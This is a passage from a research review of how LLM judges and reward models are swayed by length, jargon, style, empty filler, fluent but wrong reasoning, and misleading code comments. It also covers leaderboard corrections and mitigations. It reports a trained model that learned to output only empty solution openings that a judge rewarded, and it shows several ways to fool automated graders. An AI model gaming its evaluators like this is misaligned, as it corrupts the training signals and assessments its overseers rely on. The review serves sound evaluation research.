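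The study covered three general-purpose judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. A reward model is a language model adapted to score an answer with a single number, for use in training. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five features. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, which is worse than guessing. The general-purpose judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

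Two details make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. People could declare a tie, which is sensible when two answers have the same content, but the calculation counted a tie as a vote against the altered answer. The lengthened answers also weren't always pure filler. In the published example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Someone who wanted practical advice could reasonably prefer the long one.

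Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the human choices that the reward models had learned from. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and the jargon may have come with real expertise. But the reward models turned such slight preferences into strong ones. On the test pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged across the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

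The reward models' judgments moved closer to people's when the training data included added pairs that marked the vague, jargon-filled or lengthened answer as the worse one. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

### Answers with no content

In the extreme case, an answer contains only filler. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this case by accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with a judge's verdicts as rewards, and the model had stopped solving problems. It wrote only a few words introducing a solution, and the judge marked them correct.

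They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and a response, and had to determine whether the response matched the answer. The ten test responses were punctuation marks, blank space and stock phrases often used to open a solution. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error.

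| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest rate for one response on one set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade and to reject empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

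The averages hide large differences between question sets. Claude accepted 0.7% of empty responses to general-knowledge questions, but 28.2% of empty responses to competition mathematics questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained their most robust judge on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong, each the first sentence of a solution. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses. The resulting judge still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which alone cut false acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%, while the fragments mainly helped with the worst cases.

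One plausible explanation for why a judge would accept a punctuation mark, even when given the correct answer, is that it solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the correct answer, and accepts the response without checking what it contains. This would explain why Qwen2.5-72B did so much worse than the 7B version, since a stronger model can solve more of the problems. It also fits what happened when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false-acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes too.

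Asking the judge to reason did not reliably help. With a step-by-step prompt and a majority vote over five outputs, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH (harder school problems) | 22.1% | 51.6% |
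| AIME (competition problems) | 3.9% | 4.2% |

Reasoning hurt the judge's performance most on the easiest problems, where a small model that works step by step is most likely to reach the correct answer. We would expect this if the judge were grading its own solution instead of the response. On benchmarks, by contrast, solving the problem helped the judge find errors in an answer. Solving the problem may therefore help when there is an answer to check but hurt when there isn't. However, the experiment changed the prompt and added voting at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

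Except for the two judges with extra training, these are general models from 2024 and 2025, so their rates shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026. The judges also had to decide only whether a response was correct, so one that rejects every empty response could still score a padded correct answer above a plain one.

### Wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning

Many models now produce a chain of reasoning along with their answer, and a judge may see both. This reasoning comes from the model being judged, not from the judge. It could expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing.

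*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gave judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that had produced them. The judges marked each answer correct or incorrect and wrote no reasoning of their own. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The paper reports the judges' errors as shares of all the questions, which the table converts into separate error rates for wrong and correct answers.

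| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges accepted more answers of every kind once they saw the reasoning. In one example, about who appeared in a music video, the reasoning started with the wrong album for the song and continued coherently to the wrong name. A judge without the relevant facts can assess little except whether the reasoning is coherent.

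Tu and colleagues describe the stronger judges as more selective. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but the table shows that it also rejected far more correct answers. Its accuracy rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favours a judge that rejects more. If half of the answers had been correct and Claude had made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. Seeing the reasoning seems to have made Claude more likely to reject answers in general, as well as helping it to spot the wrong ones.

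Even the strong judges became more accepting when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B. Tu and colleagues suggest this happened because DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more plausible arguments for its mistakes. A judge that rejects a small model's flawed reasoning may therefore still accept a stronger model's.

They also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and most of the judges penalised them. When the statements came at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When they came at the end, the rates fell only to 86.0% and 39.2%. So the weaker judges penalised filler that was obviously off the subject but were swayed by text that sounded relevant, which is the kind that language models usually write. They weren't simply rewarding extra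 words. DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted most strongly as a judge, accepting only 1% of the answers when the statements came at the beginning, although 44.8% of the answers were correct.

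## What leaderboards and human ratings show about length and style

In a padding experiment, the researcher knows that the extra words add nothing. Leaderboards rank models on unedited answers, so a judge that prefers longer ones may be rewarding either filler or useful content. The quality of an answer affects both its length and its chance of winning, a problem called confounding, so a correlation between length and verdict doesn't show bias.

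### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and recorded how the win rate changed. They then corrected the win rate for length.

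| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

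$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length. In it, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh keeps very large differences from counting much more than large ones. The third accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

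This invented example uses 100 instructions and leaves out the third term. The model's answer is longer in 75 cases and shorter in 25, always by the same amount.

| Model's answer | Instructions | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 75 | 45 | 60% | +0.405 |
| Shorter | 25 | 10 | 40% | −0.405 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 55% | |

If $\theta$ is the model term and $t$ is the size of the length term, then $\theta + t = 0.405$ and $\theta - t = -0.405$, so $\theta = 0$. At equal length, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. The model's 55 to 45 lead disappears because it came from writing long answers more often than short ones.

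But the same 100 results could also occur if the model writes more on subjects it knows well and wins there on merit. In that case, the correction would take away five points the model deserved. The table does not show which explanation is right.

Dubois and colleagues showed an extreme case of this problem. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the basic correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness, when the truncated answers lost because they contained almost nothing. Penalizing large length effects lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

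On the real leaderboard, the correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. The corrected ranking also matched human votes on Chatbot Arena better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models. This suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking ignores filler, since the voters may like filler too.

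### Correcting people's votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks people to vote between two anonymous answers to their own question. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds a term for differences in presentation:

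$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in length and in the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements, and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each. The regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone. Each difference is relative to the total, so the length feature starts from

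$$\frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A + \text{len}_B}$$

This makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens large (0.33) and the difference between 500 and 520 negligible (0.02). The same regression works for a benchmark such as Arena-Hard, using a judge's choices instead of the votes.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

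LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that length may go together with quality. A step-by-step explanation, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better. The coefficients also depend on what the regression includes. Adding length cut the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from lists appearing in longer answers. The coefficient for length could shrink in the same way if the regression included a measure of quality, which LMSYS did not have.

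The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also ranks models by people's votes and controls for length, markdown and loading time. Voters favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with deeper thought, but adds that some factor missing from the statistical model could explain the pattern. Few people enjoy waiting, so this result is a good reason not to assume that the length coefficient reflects a simple taste for length.

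Leaderboards still use these corrections, though not everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 its ranking of models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation. Its style-controlled text ranking was still in use after that. A maintainer added Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, to the published data after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing.

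### Filler that the corrections miss

Both corrections adjust for features that software can count. Suppose the padded salt answer competes with an answer of the same length that discusses cold weather and sand. Neither contains any markdown, so every entry in $z$ is zero and the correction does nothing. If the judge prefers the padded answer, that mistake stays in the ranking. The corrections also don't adjust for the jargon and vague claims that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

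Adding features to style control helps only if someone can define them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to the number of emoji and the emotional tone of an answer. A count of sentences that add nothing would be more useful, but a judge would have to identify them, and that judge might have the same bias.

### Which criteria go with the overall verdict

Another way to study unedited answers is to have the judge score several qualities separately and see which ones go with its overall choice, as *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) did on Arena-Hard. The judge had to briefly justify and rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving its overall verdict, so this was a reasoning-first judge. The prompt included instructions not to favour longer answers or mix the criteria.

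The table gives the correlation between each criterion and the overall score, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The style result is odd. The prompt defined good style as avoiding generic introductions, pat summaries and unnecessary lists, yet an 8-billion-parameter model that produced "verbose, didactic, blandly polite responses" ranked above GPT-4. One of the top model's answers, to a question about building a chatbot, has poor style by the prompt's definition, because it opens with "What a fantastic idea!", has five headed sections, and closes with a summary and "Good luck!"

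Feuer and colleagues' correlations don't quite establish their conclusion that judges put style ahead of substance, because the criteria overlap. In an analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, its ratings for correctness, completeness and style largely rose and fell together. The judge may have chosen on style, or it may have formed a general impression and rated all three to match. Either way, a reader can't treat the three justifications as independent checks. Its conciseness ratings varied separately and had almost no connection with the overall score. This is partly legitimate, since a more complete answer is usually less concise, but it also means that a judge can mark an answer down for rambling and still prefer it.

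They also altered the top model's answers and measured how much of its benchmark score it lost, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Comparing the second and third rows needs some care because the false fact could be a single sentence in a very long answer. In one case, advice to normalise the chatbot's data became advice not to. The concise versions lost helpful tips and code comments as well as filler, so part of the 63% may reflect missing content. Even so, it is hard to see why a judge told to value correctness and conciseness would penalise brevity nearly five times as much as a factual error.

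Chehbouni and colleagues describe this kind of overlap as a failure of discriminant validity, meaning that a score for one quality also measures another. They cite work showing that judges often score by an interpretation of a criterion that differs from the definition in the prompt, and that judges confuse fluency with relevance. Filler is fluent but irrelevant, so a judge that confuses the two scores it too high on relevance, the criterion that should penalize it.

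Separate justifications can expose such mistakes only if they are faithful. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed studies of judges' explanations, which found that writing explanations could bring scores closer to human ones. Those that examined the explanations themselves checked whether the text was coherent or stayed the same from run to run. A judge that chose based on style but always wrote a sensible paragraph about accuracy would pass both checks.

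### When the reference labels favour length

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of votes, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. At that gap, a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with voters about two thirds of the time, and more often if the count excluded ties. Some of those longer answers were surely better, but the agreement rate would be the same if they weren't.

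For eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that scores from Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks that rely on correct answers. People also care about things an answer key doesn't measure, such as clarity, so the gap isn't all bias. But it does mean a judge can agree well with people without being especially good at recognising correct answers.

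Human labels are also noisy. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers, and different people saw the same pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying ability, and on 33.2% when a single model wrote them all. When people can hardly tell which of two answers is better, even a mild preference for length can decide the label. Chehbouni and colleagues add that studies often give people and LLM judges different rating tasks. For the SummEval dataset, people rated five summaries side by side from 1 to 5, whereas LLM judges in later studies rated summaries alone or in pairs, on other scales and with different definitions of fluency.

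Some reference labels give full marks to answers padded with filler. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, published in December 2025, includes an example from JudgeLM-100K, a dataset for training judges. The task was to suggest a title for an article about technology and the music industry. One answer contained only a suitable title. The other gave a title, followed by a poem about the moon and an essay on global warming that stopped mid-sentence. The reference label gave both answers 10 out of 10.

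In a second example, someone asked whether eating too many eggs causes diarrhoea. The answer "no" got 2, and a long list of unrelated questions got 4. Near its end, the list does repeat the original question and answer it correctly, so the paper is too harsh in calling it completely irrelevant. A third example favours the shorter answer, so these cases don't show how common the problem is in the dataset. They do show that a judge could match the reference exactly by giving the wandering title answer 10, and would count as less accurate if it took off points for the poem and the essay.

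## Whether reasoning first protects a judge against filler

To test whether reasoning makes filler less effective, an experimenter has to vary both whether the judge reasons before its verdict and whether one of the answers contains filler. In this invented example, a judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and the experimenter adds the filler to the wrong one.

| Format | Right verdicts, plain answers | Right verdicts, wrong answer padded | Cost of padding |
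|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Reasoning-first | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

With padding present, the reasoning-first judge is right 18 points more often. But padding costs both formats 8 points, so reasoning has made the judge better at the task without making it more resistant to filler. Someone who ran only the padded condition would see the 18 points and could easily credit them to resistance. If $A$ is the share of right verdicts, the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

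$$\text{protection} = \big(A_{\text{score-only}}^{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{score-only}}^{\text{padded}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{reasoning}}^{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{reasoning}}^{\text{padded}}\big)$$

Here it is 8 − 8 = 0. Few studies report all four numbers for the same answers.

### Thinking mode and padded wrong answers

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on the RewardBench pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with thinking mode on and off. The paper also tested other ways to improve the judge with thinking off. The table gives the 4B judge's accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, and the computation each method needed.

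| Method | Accuracy | Computation (plain prompt = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, thinking off | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| Best of several verdicts | 80.0% | 3.00 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.42, plus the cost of writing the reference |
| Plain prompt, thinking on | 89.7% | 1.82 |

Thinking added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation, and the two smaller judges gained about 10 points each. Size still mattered, since the 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on Chat Hard, a category drawn mostly from the LLMBar pairs with an attractive wrong answer.

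With thinking "off", the judge still wrote more than a verdict. The study's compute estimates imply that the 4B judge's output was about a fifth to a third as long as its prompt, far longer than a verdict alone. The comparison is mainly between short and long reasoning, as in *Reasoning Is Not Free*.

To test padding, Jayarao and colleagues took pairs with verifiable answers and had another model lengthen the worse answer with redundant sentences. The 4B judge scored 83.48 with thinking on and 73.86 with it off, and they conclude that thinking helps the judge disregard length. But both scores were measured on padded pairs, like the middle column of the invented table, so they don't show how much padding changed the judge's accuracy. The closest thing to an unpadded baseline is the same judge's ordinary accuracy in the two categories the padding test covered.

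| Category | Ordinary pairs, thinking off | Ordinary pairs, thinking on | Padded pairs, thinking off | Padded pairs, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| Average | 68.6 | 87.4 | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking raised the judge's accuracy by 18.9 points on ordinary pairs and 9.6 points on padded ones. The 9.6-point gain could come entirely from the judge being more accurate in general when it thinks, with no special resistance to filler. The smaller gain on padded pairs doesn't show that thinking made the judge more vulnerable to filler, because those pairs came from a smaller sample and may have been easier or harder than the ordinary ones.

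It is also unclear what the padding scores measure. The table's caption calls them accuracy, while the text calls them consistency, which could mean the share of verdicts that stayed the same after padding. If they are consistency scores, they come closer to measuring how much padding affected the judge. But the judge was less stable with thinking off even when the answers to Chat Hard questions merely swapped places, changing about 27% of its verdicts, compared with 20% with thinking on. Without a repeat run on unpadded answers, we can't rule out that some of the changes after padding came from the same instability.

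The padding also went only into the worse answer, so a judge could pass by finding the error. The Chat Hard results on ordinary pairs have the same limitation, but the judge got 22.5% of those pairs right only with thinking, compared with 4.0% only without it. Long reasoning evidently helps a small judge reject a polished answer that doesn't do what the user asked.

For one set of pairs, Jayarao and colleagues wrote a rubric that told the judge to check that "every sentence adds value" and to ignore length. They ran the padding test only with the plain prompt, so we can't tell whether this instruction, which takes little compute, would have worked as well as thinking.

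### Reasoning by criteria, and evidence locking

Tapwal and colleagues varied the judge's format more directly. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) each compare two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the summaries were two paraphrases by the same model, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

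The judges used three formats. In the direct format, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criterion-guided format, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third format was evidence locking, in which the judge records quoted evidence and then scores from those notes alone. It has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** For each summary and each criterion, the judge writes a short note and quotes the words that support it. It gives no scores and no verdict.
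2. **Score the notes.** The notes are now fixed. The judge gives each summary 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes and adding no new evidence.
3. **Add up.** The judge combines the scores with equal weights, names the better summary or a tie, and justifies the verdict in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Here is how a judge might compare the plain and padded answers about salt in this way. The notes and scores are invented.

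| Criterion | Note on the plain answer | Score | Note on the padded answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "lowers the freezing point of water" is correct | 5 | Same words, also correct | 5 |
| Completeness | "a few degrees below 0 °C" gives a range, but nothing covers severe cold | 4 | Same words, same gap | 4 |
| Conciseness | No wasted words | 5 | "several factors to consider" names no factor | 3 |
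| Fluency | Clear | 5 | Clear | 5 |
| Total | | 19 | | 17 |

To raise the padded answer's completeness score, the judge would have to quote something the plain answer lacks, and the extra sentences contain only general remarks. A less careful judge might still quote "Icy roads are an important safety concern" and credit the answer with useful context, because having to quote words doesn't ensure that the judge values them correctly.

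In the earlier notation, an ordinary reasoning-first judge scores from $p(s \mid a, r)$, where it can still see the answer $a$. Strict locking would remove the answer before the scoring step, so the judge would score from $p(s \mid r)$, using only the notes $r$. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print leaves the document and both summaries in view and relies on the judge to follow an instruction to use only the notes. Even strict locking wouldn't stop filler from influencing the notes.

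### How they measured the effect of padding

Tapwal and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts before and after they appended redundant text to one summary. There are three possible verdicts: the padded summary, the other summary, or a tie. Let $g$ be the increase in the share of verdicts of each type, counted as zero if the share fell. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their anchoring measure is

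$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{g_{\text{padded}}}{g_{\text{padded}} + g_{\text{other}} + g_{\text{tie}}}$$

Anchoring is the fraction of the movement that went towards the padded summary, so it measures the direction of the change, not its size. Suppose a judge starts with 10% for each summary and 80% ties. If padding changes this to 11% for the padded summary, 10% for the other and 79% ties, anchoring is 1 because all the movement is towards the padded summary. If the result is instead 50%, 10% and 40%, anchoring is still 1, although padding has changed 40 times as many verdicts. The study therefore also reports $g_{\text{padded}}$ itself, shown here in percentage points. The ranges cover the five judges.

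| Format | Anchoring | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that echo the padding cue | Ties before padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 0% |
| Criterion-guided | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 71–84% |
| Evidence locking | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 82–94% |

The actual shifts of the criterion-guided and direct judges overlap, although the anchoring scores make the criterion-guided judges look far worse. Evidence locking differs more clearly from the criterion-guided format, since it almost eliminated the shift in all five judges. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone produced the same ranking of formats.

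The explanations changed too. Up to 70% of the criterion-guided judges' explanations reflected the cue, for example by describing length as detail. This fits the tilted rationale described at the start, but it doesn't show that the wording caused the verdict.

### Problems with the comparison

According to the paper, criterion-guided judges write notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt doesn't include that instruction. It lists the four criteria and then specifies a record with the verdict first and a short explanation second, as in the direct format. If the judges received this prompt, both formats put the verdict first and differed only in a sentence naming the criteria. The result would then show that naming criteria can make padding more effective, but it would not be evidence about the effect of reasoning before the verdict.

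The anchoring scores for the direct format are also puzzling. In the label experiments, this format never produced a tie. Without ties, any gain for one summary is an equal loss for the other, so anchoring can only be 0 or 1. The reported scores of 0.35 to 0.70 are possible if the judges began to declare ties once one summary was longer, but that seems odd, because the padding made the two summaries less alike. The published verdict counts cover the label experiments but not the padding experiments, so readers can't check whether this happened.

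Locking also produced more ties, and the human check shows that ties were mostly correct on these pairs. But a useless judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect anchoring score of 0 and a shift of 0. The experiment lacks control pairs in which the longer summary really is more complete. Tapwal and colleagues did compare model-written summaries with much weaker ones made by older software, and the judges almost always chose the model's summary. They don't report those results by format, so locked judges may still miss real differences in quality.

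The study ran each judge once and reports no confidence intervals. If the padding test used all 1,000 pairs, chance would rarely shift a direct judge by more than about 4 points. In that case, the smallest shifts in the direct format could be noise, but the contrast between 9–14 points and 0–2 points is too large to be.

The label tests are harder to interpret. One paraphrase was labeled as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. A judge that follows labels should change its choice when they are swapped. When giving a direct verdict, Mistral-7B chose one of the paraphrases 550 times in 1,000 without labels, all 1,000 times with labels, and all 1,000 times after the labels were swapped. Adding labels evidently affected its choice, regardless of what they said. Tapwal and colleagues describe the direct judges' anchoring under swapped labels as negligible in one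 passage and strong in another. With evidence locking, Mistral chose that same paraphrase about 90 times in each of the three conditions and mostly declared ties. Locking does seem to have kept the verdicts steady, though it is unclear what moved them in the other formats.

Evidence locking is therefore promising but barely tested. The only tests used small judges to compare summaries, where the judge can quote the source document. A question such as the one about salt has no source document, so the note on accuracy would depend on what the judge learned in training.

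### Checking code with test cases

Code offers a more objective check than a quotation, because a program either gives the right output or doesn't. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked judges whether programs written for beginners' coding contests were correct. They then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did. One change was to insert functions the program never uses, the closest thing in code to filler.

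The researchers' ordinary prompt already asked the judge to reason through the program before giving a verdict, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still accepted more Python programs as unused functions were added to them.

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
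| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one because the judge accepted over half of the broken programs that had six or more unused functions. As with prose, the response to filler depends on the judge. A single unused function made GPT-4o accept fewer Python programs, both working and broken.

Moon and colleagues then tried a more structured procedure. The model first read only the task and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and the expected output. It then received the program and worked through what it would do with each input. The table shows how much three changes to the code raised or lowered the share of programs Gemini accepted.

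| Change to the code | Ordinary reasoning: correct / incorrect programs | With test cases: correct / incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Comment that misdescribes the task | −10.8 / −13.0 points | −3.3 / −3.4 points |
| Comment reading "correct code" | +8.4 / +11.7 points | +8.1 / +6.7 points |
| One unused function | +1.9 / +6.7 points | +4.0 / +5.2 points |

Test cases greatly reduced the effect of the misleading comment, probably because the model wrote them before it saw the code, so the comment couldn't influence what the judge was looking for. They helped much less against the comment claiming that the code was correct. They made no overall difference against the unused function, where the average shift was 4.3 points without test cases and 4.6 with them. They also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

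An important weakness of the procedure is that nobody ran the programs. The model predicted their output by reasoning, and its prediction could be wrong or based on the model's general impression of the code. The model could also write the wrong expected output. In one published case under the ordinary prompt, the judge reasoned soundly about a faulty program but still called it correct after someone added a comment saying it was correct. Running the test cases would remove that gap between the check and the verdict.

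### A second model that looks for bias

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) adds another model to criticise the judge's verdicts, without changing the judge's format. This "reasoning-based bias detector" reads the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and decides whether the verdict looks biased. If it does, the judge reads the analysis and reconsiders. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a maximum number of rounds.

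To train the detector, Yang and colleagues had a stronger reasoning model explain why particular verdicts were or weren't biased. They kept only the roughly 1,670 explanations that reached the right conclusion and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them.

Their verbosity test used school mathematics problems. The ordinary version paired a correct solution, including its working, with a wrong solution of similar length. In the altered version, they cut the correct solution to its final answer, about two tokens long, while the wrong one still averaged 139 tokens. On the altered pairs, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 71.6% of the time on its own and 91.2% with the 8B detector. Adding the detector raised Claude 3.5 Haiku from 22.6% to 87.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 20.2% to 92.0%.

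These are very large gains, but part of them probably came from the detector's mathematical analysis showing Llama which answer was correct. With the detector, Llama was right on 92.0% of the altered pairs but on both versions of a problem only 44.0% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the ordinary pairs. If the detector had only removed a bias towards length, Llama shouldn't have done far better with a bare number than with a full solution.

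Consistent with this, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's conclusion that its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis, which compares the two answers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning matters. It does seem to matter here, but the analysis may have helped by solving the problem. Giving GPT-4o a worked solution that never mentioned bias would be a useful comparison.

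The test also doesn't isolate the effect of padding, because it removes content from the better answer instead of adding filler to the worse one, and a reader could reasonably want to see some working. The 8B detector helped much less on other benchmarks. When it targeted verbosity, average accuracy across eight judges rose from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench. The 14B detector raised accuracy to 79.2% on LLMBar and 77.3% on JudgeBench.

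The detector did pass one important control, a set of problems that Yang and colleagues built so that the longer answer was always correct. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels got every one of these wrong, presumably because it had learned to treat any verdict for a longer answer as suspect. The version trained on written reasoning still did well.

### Text that sounds like reasoning

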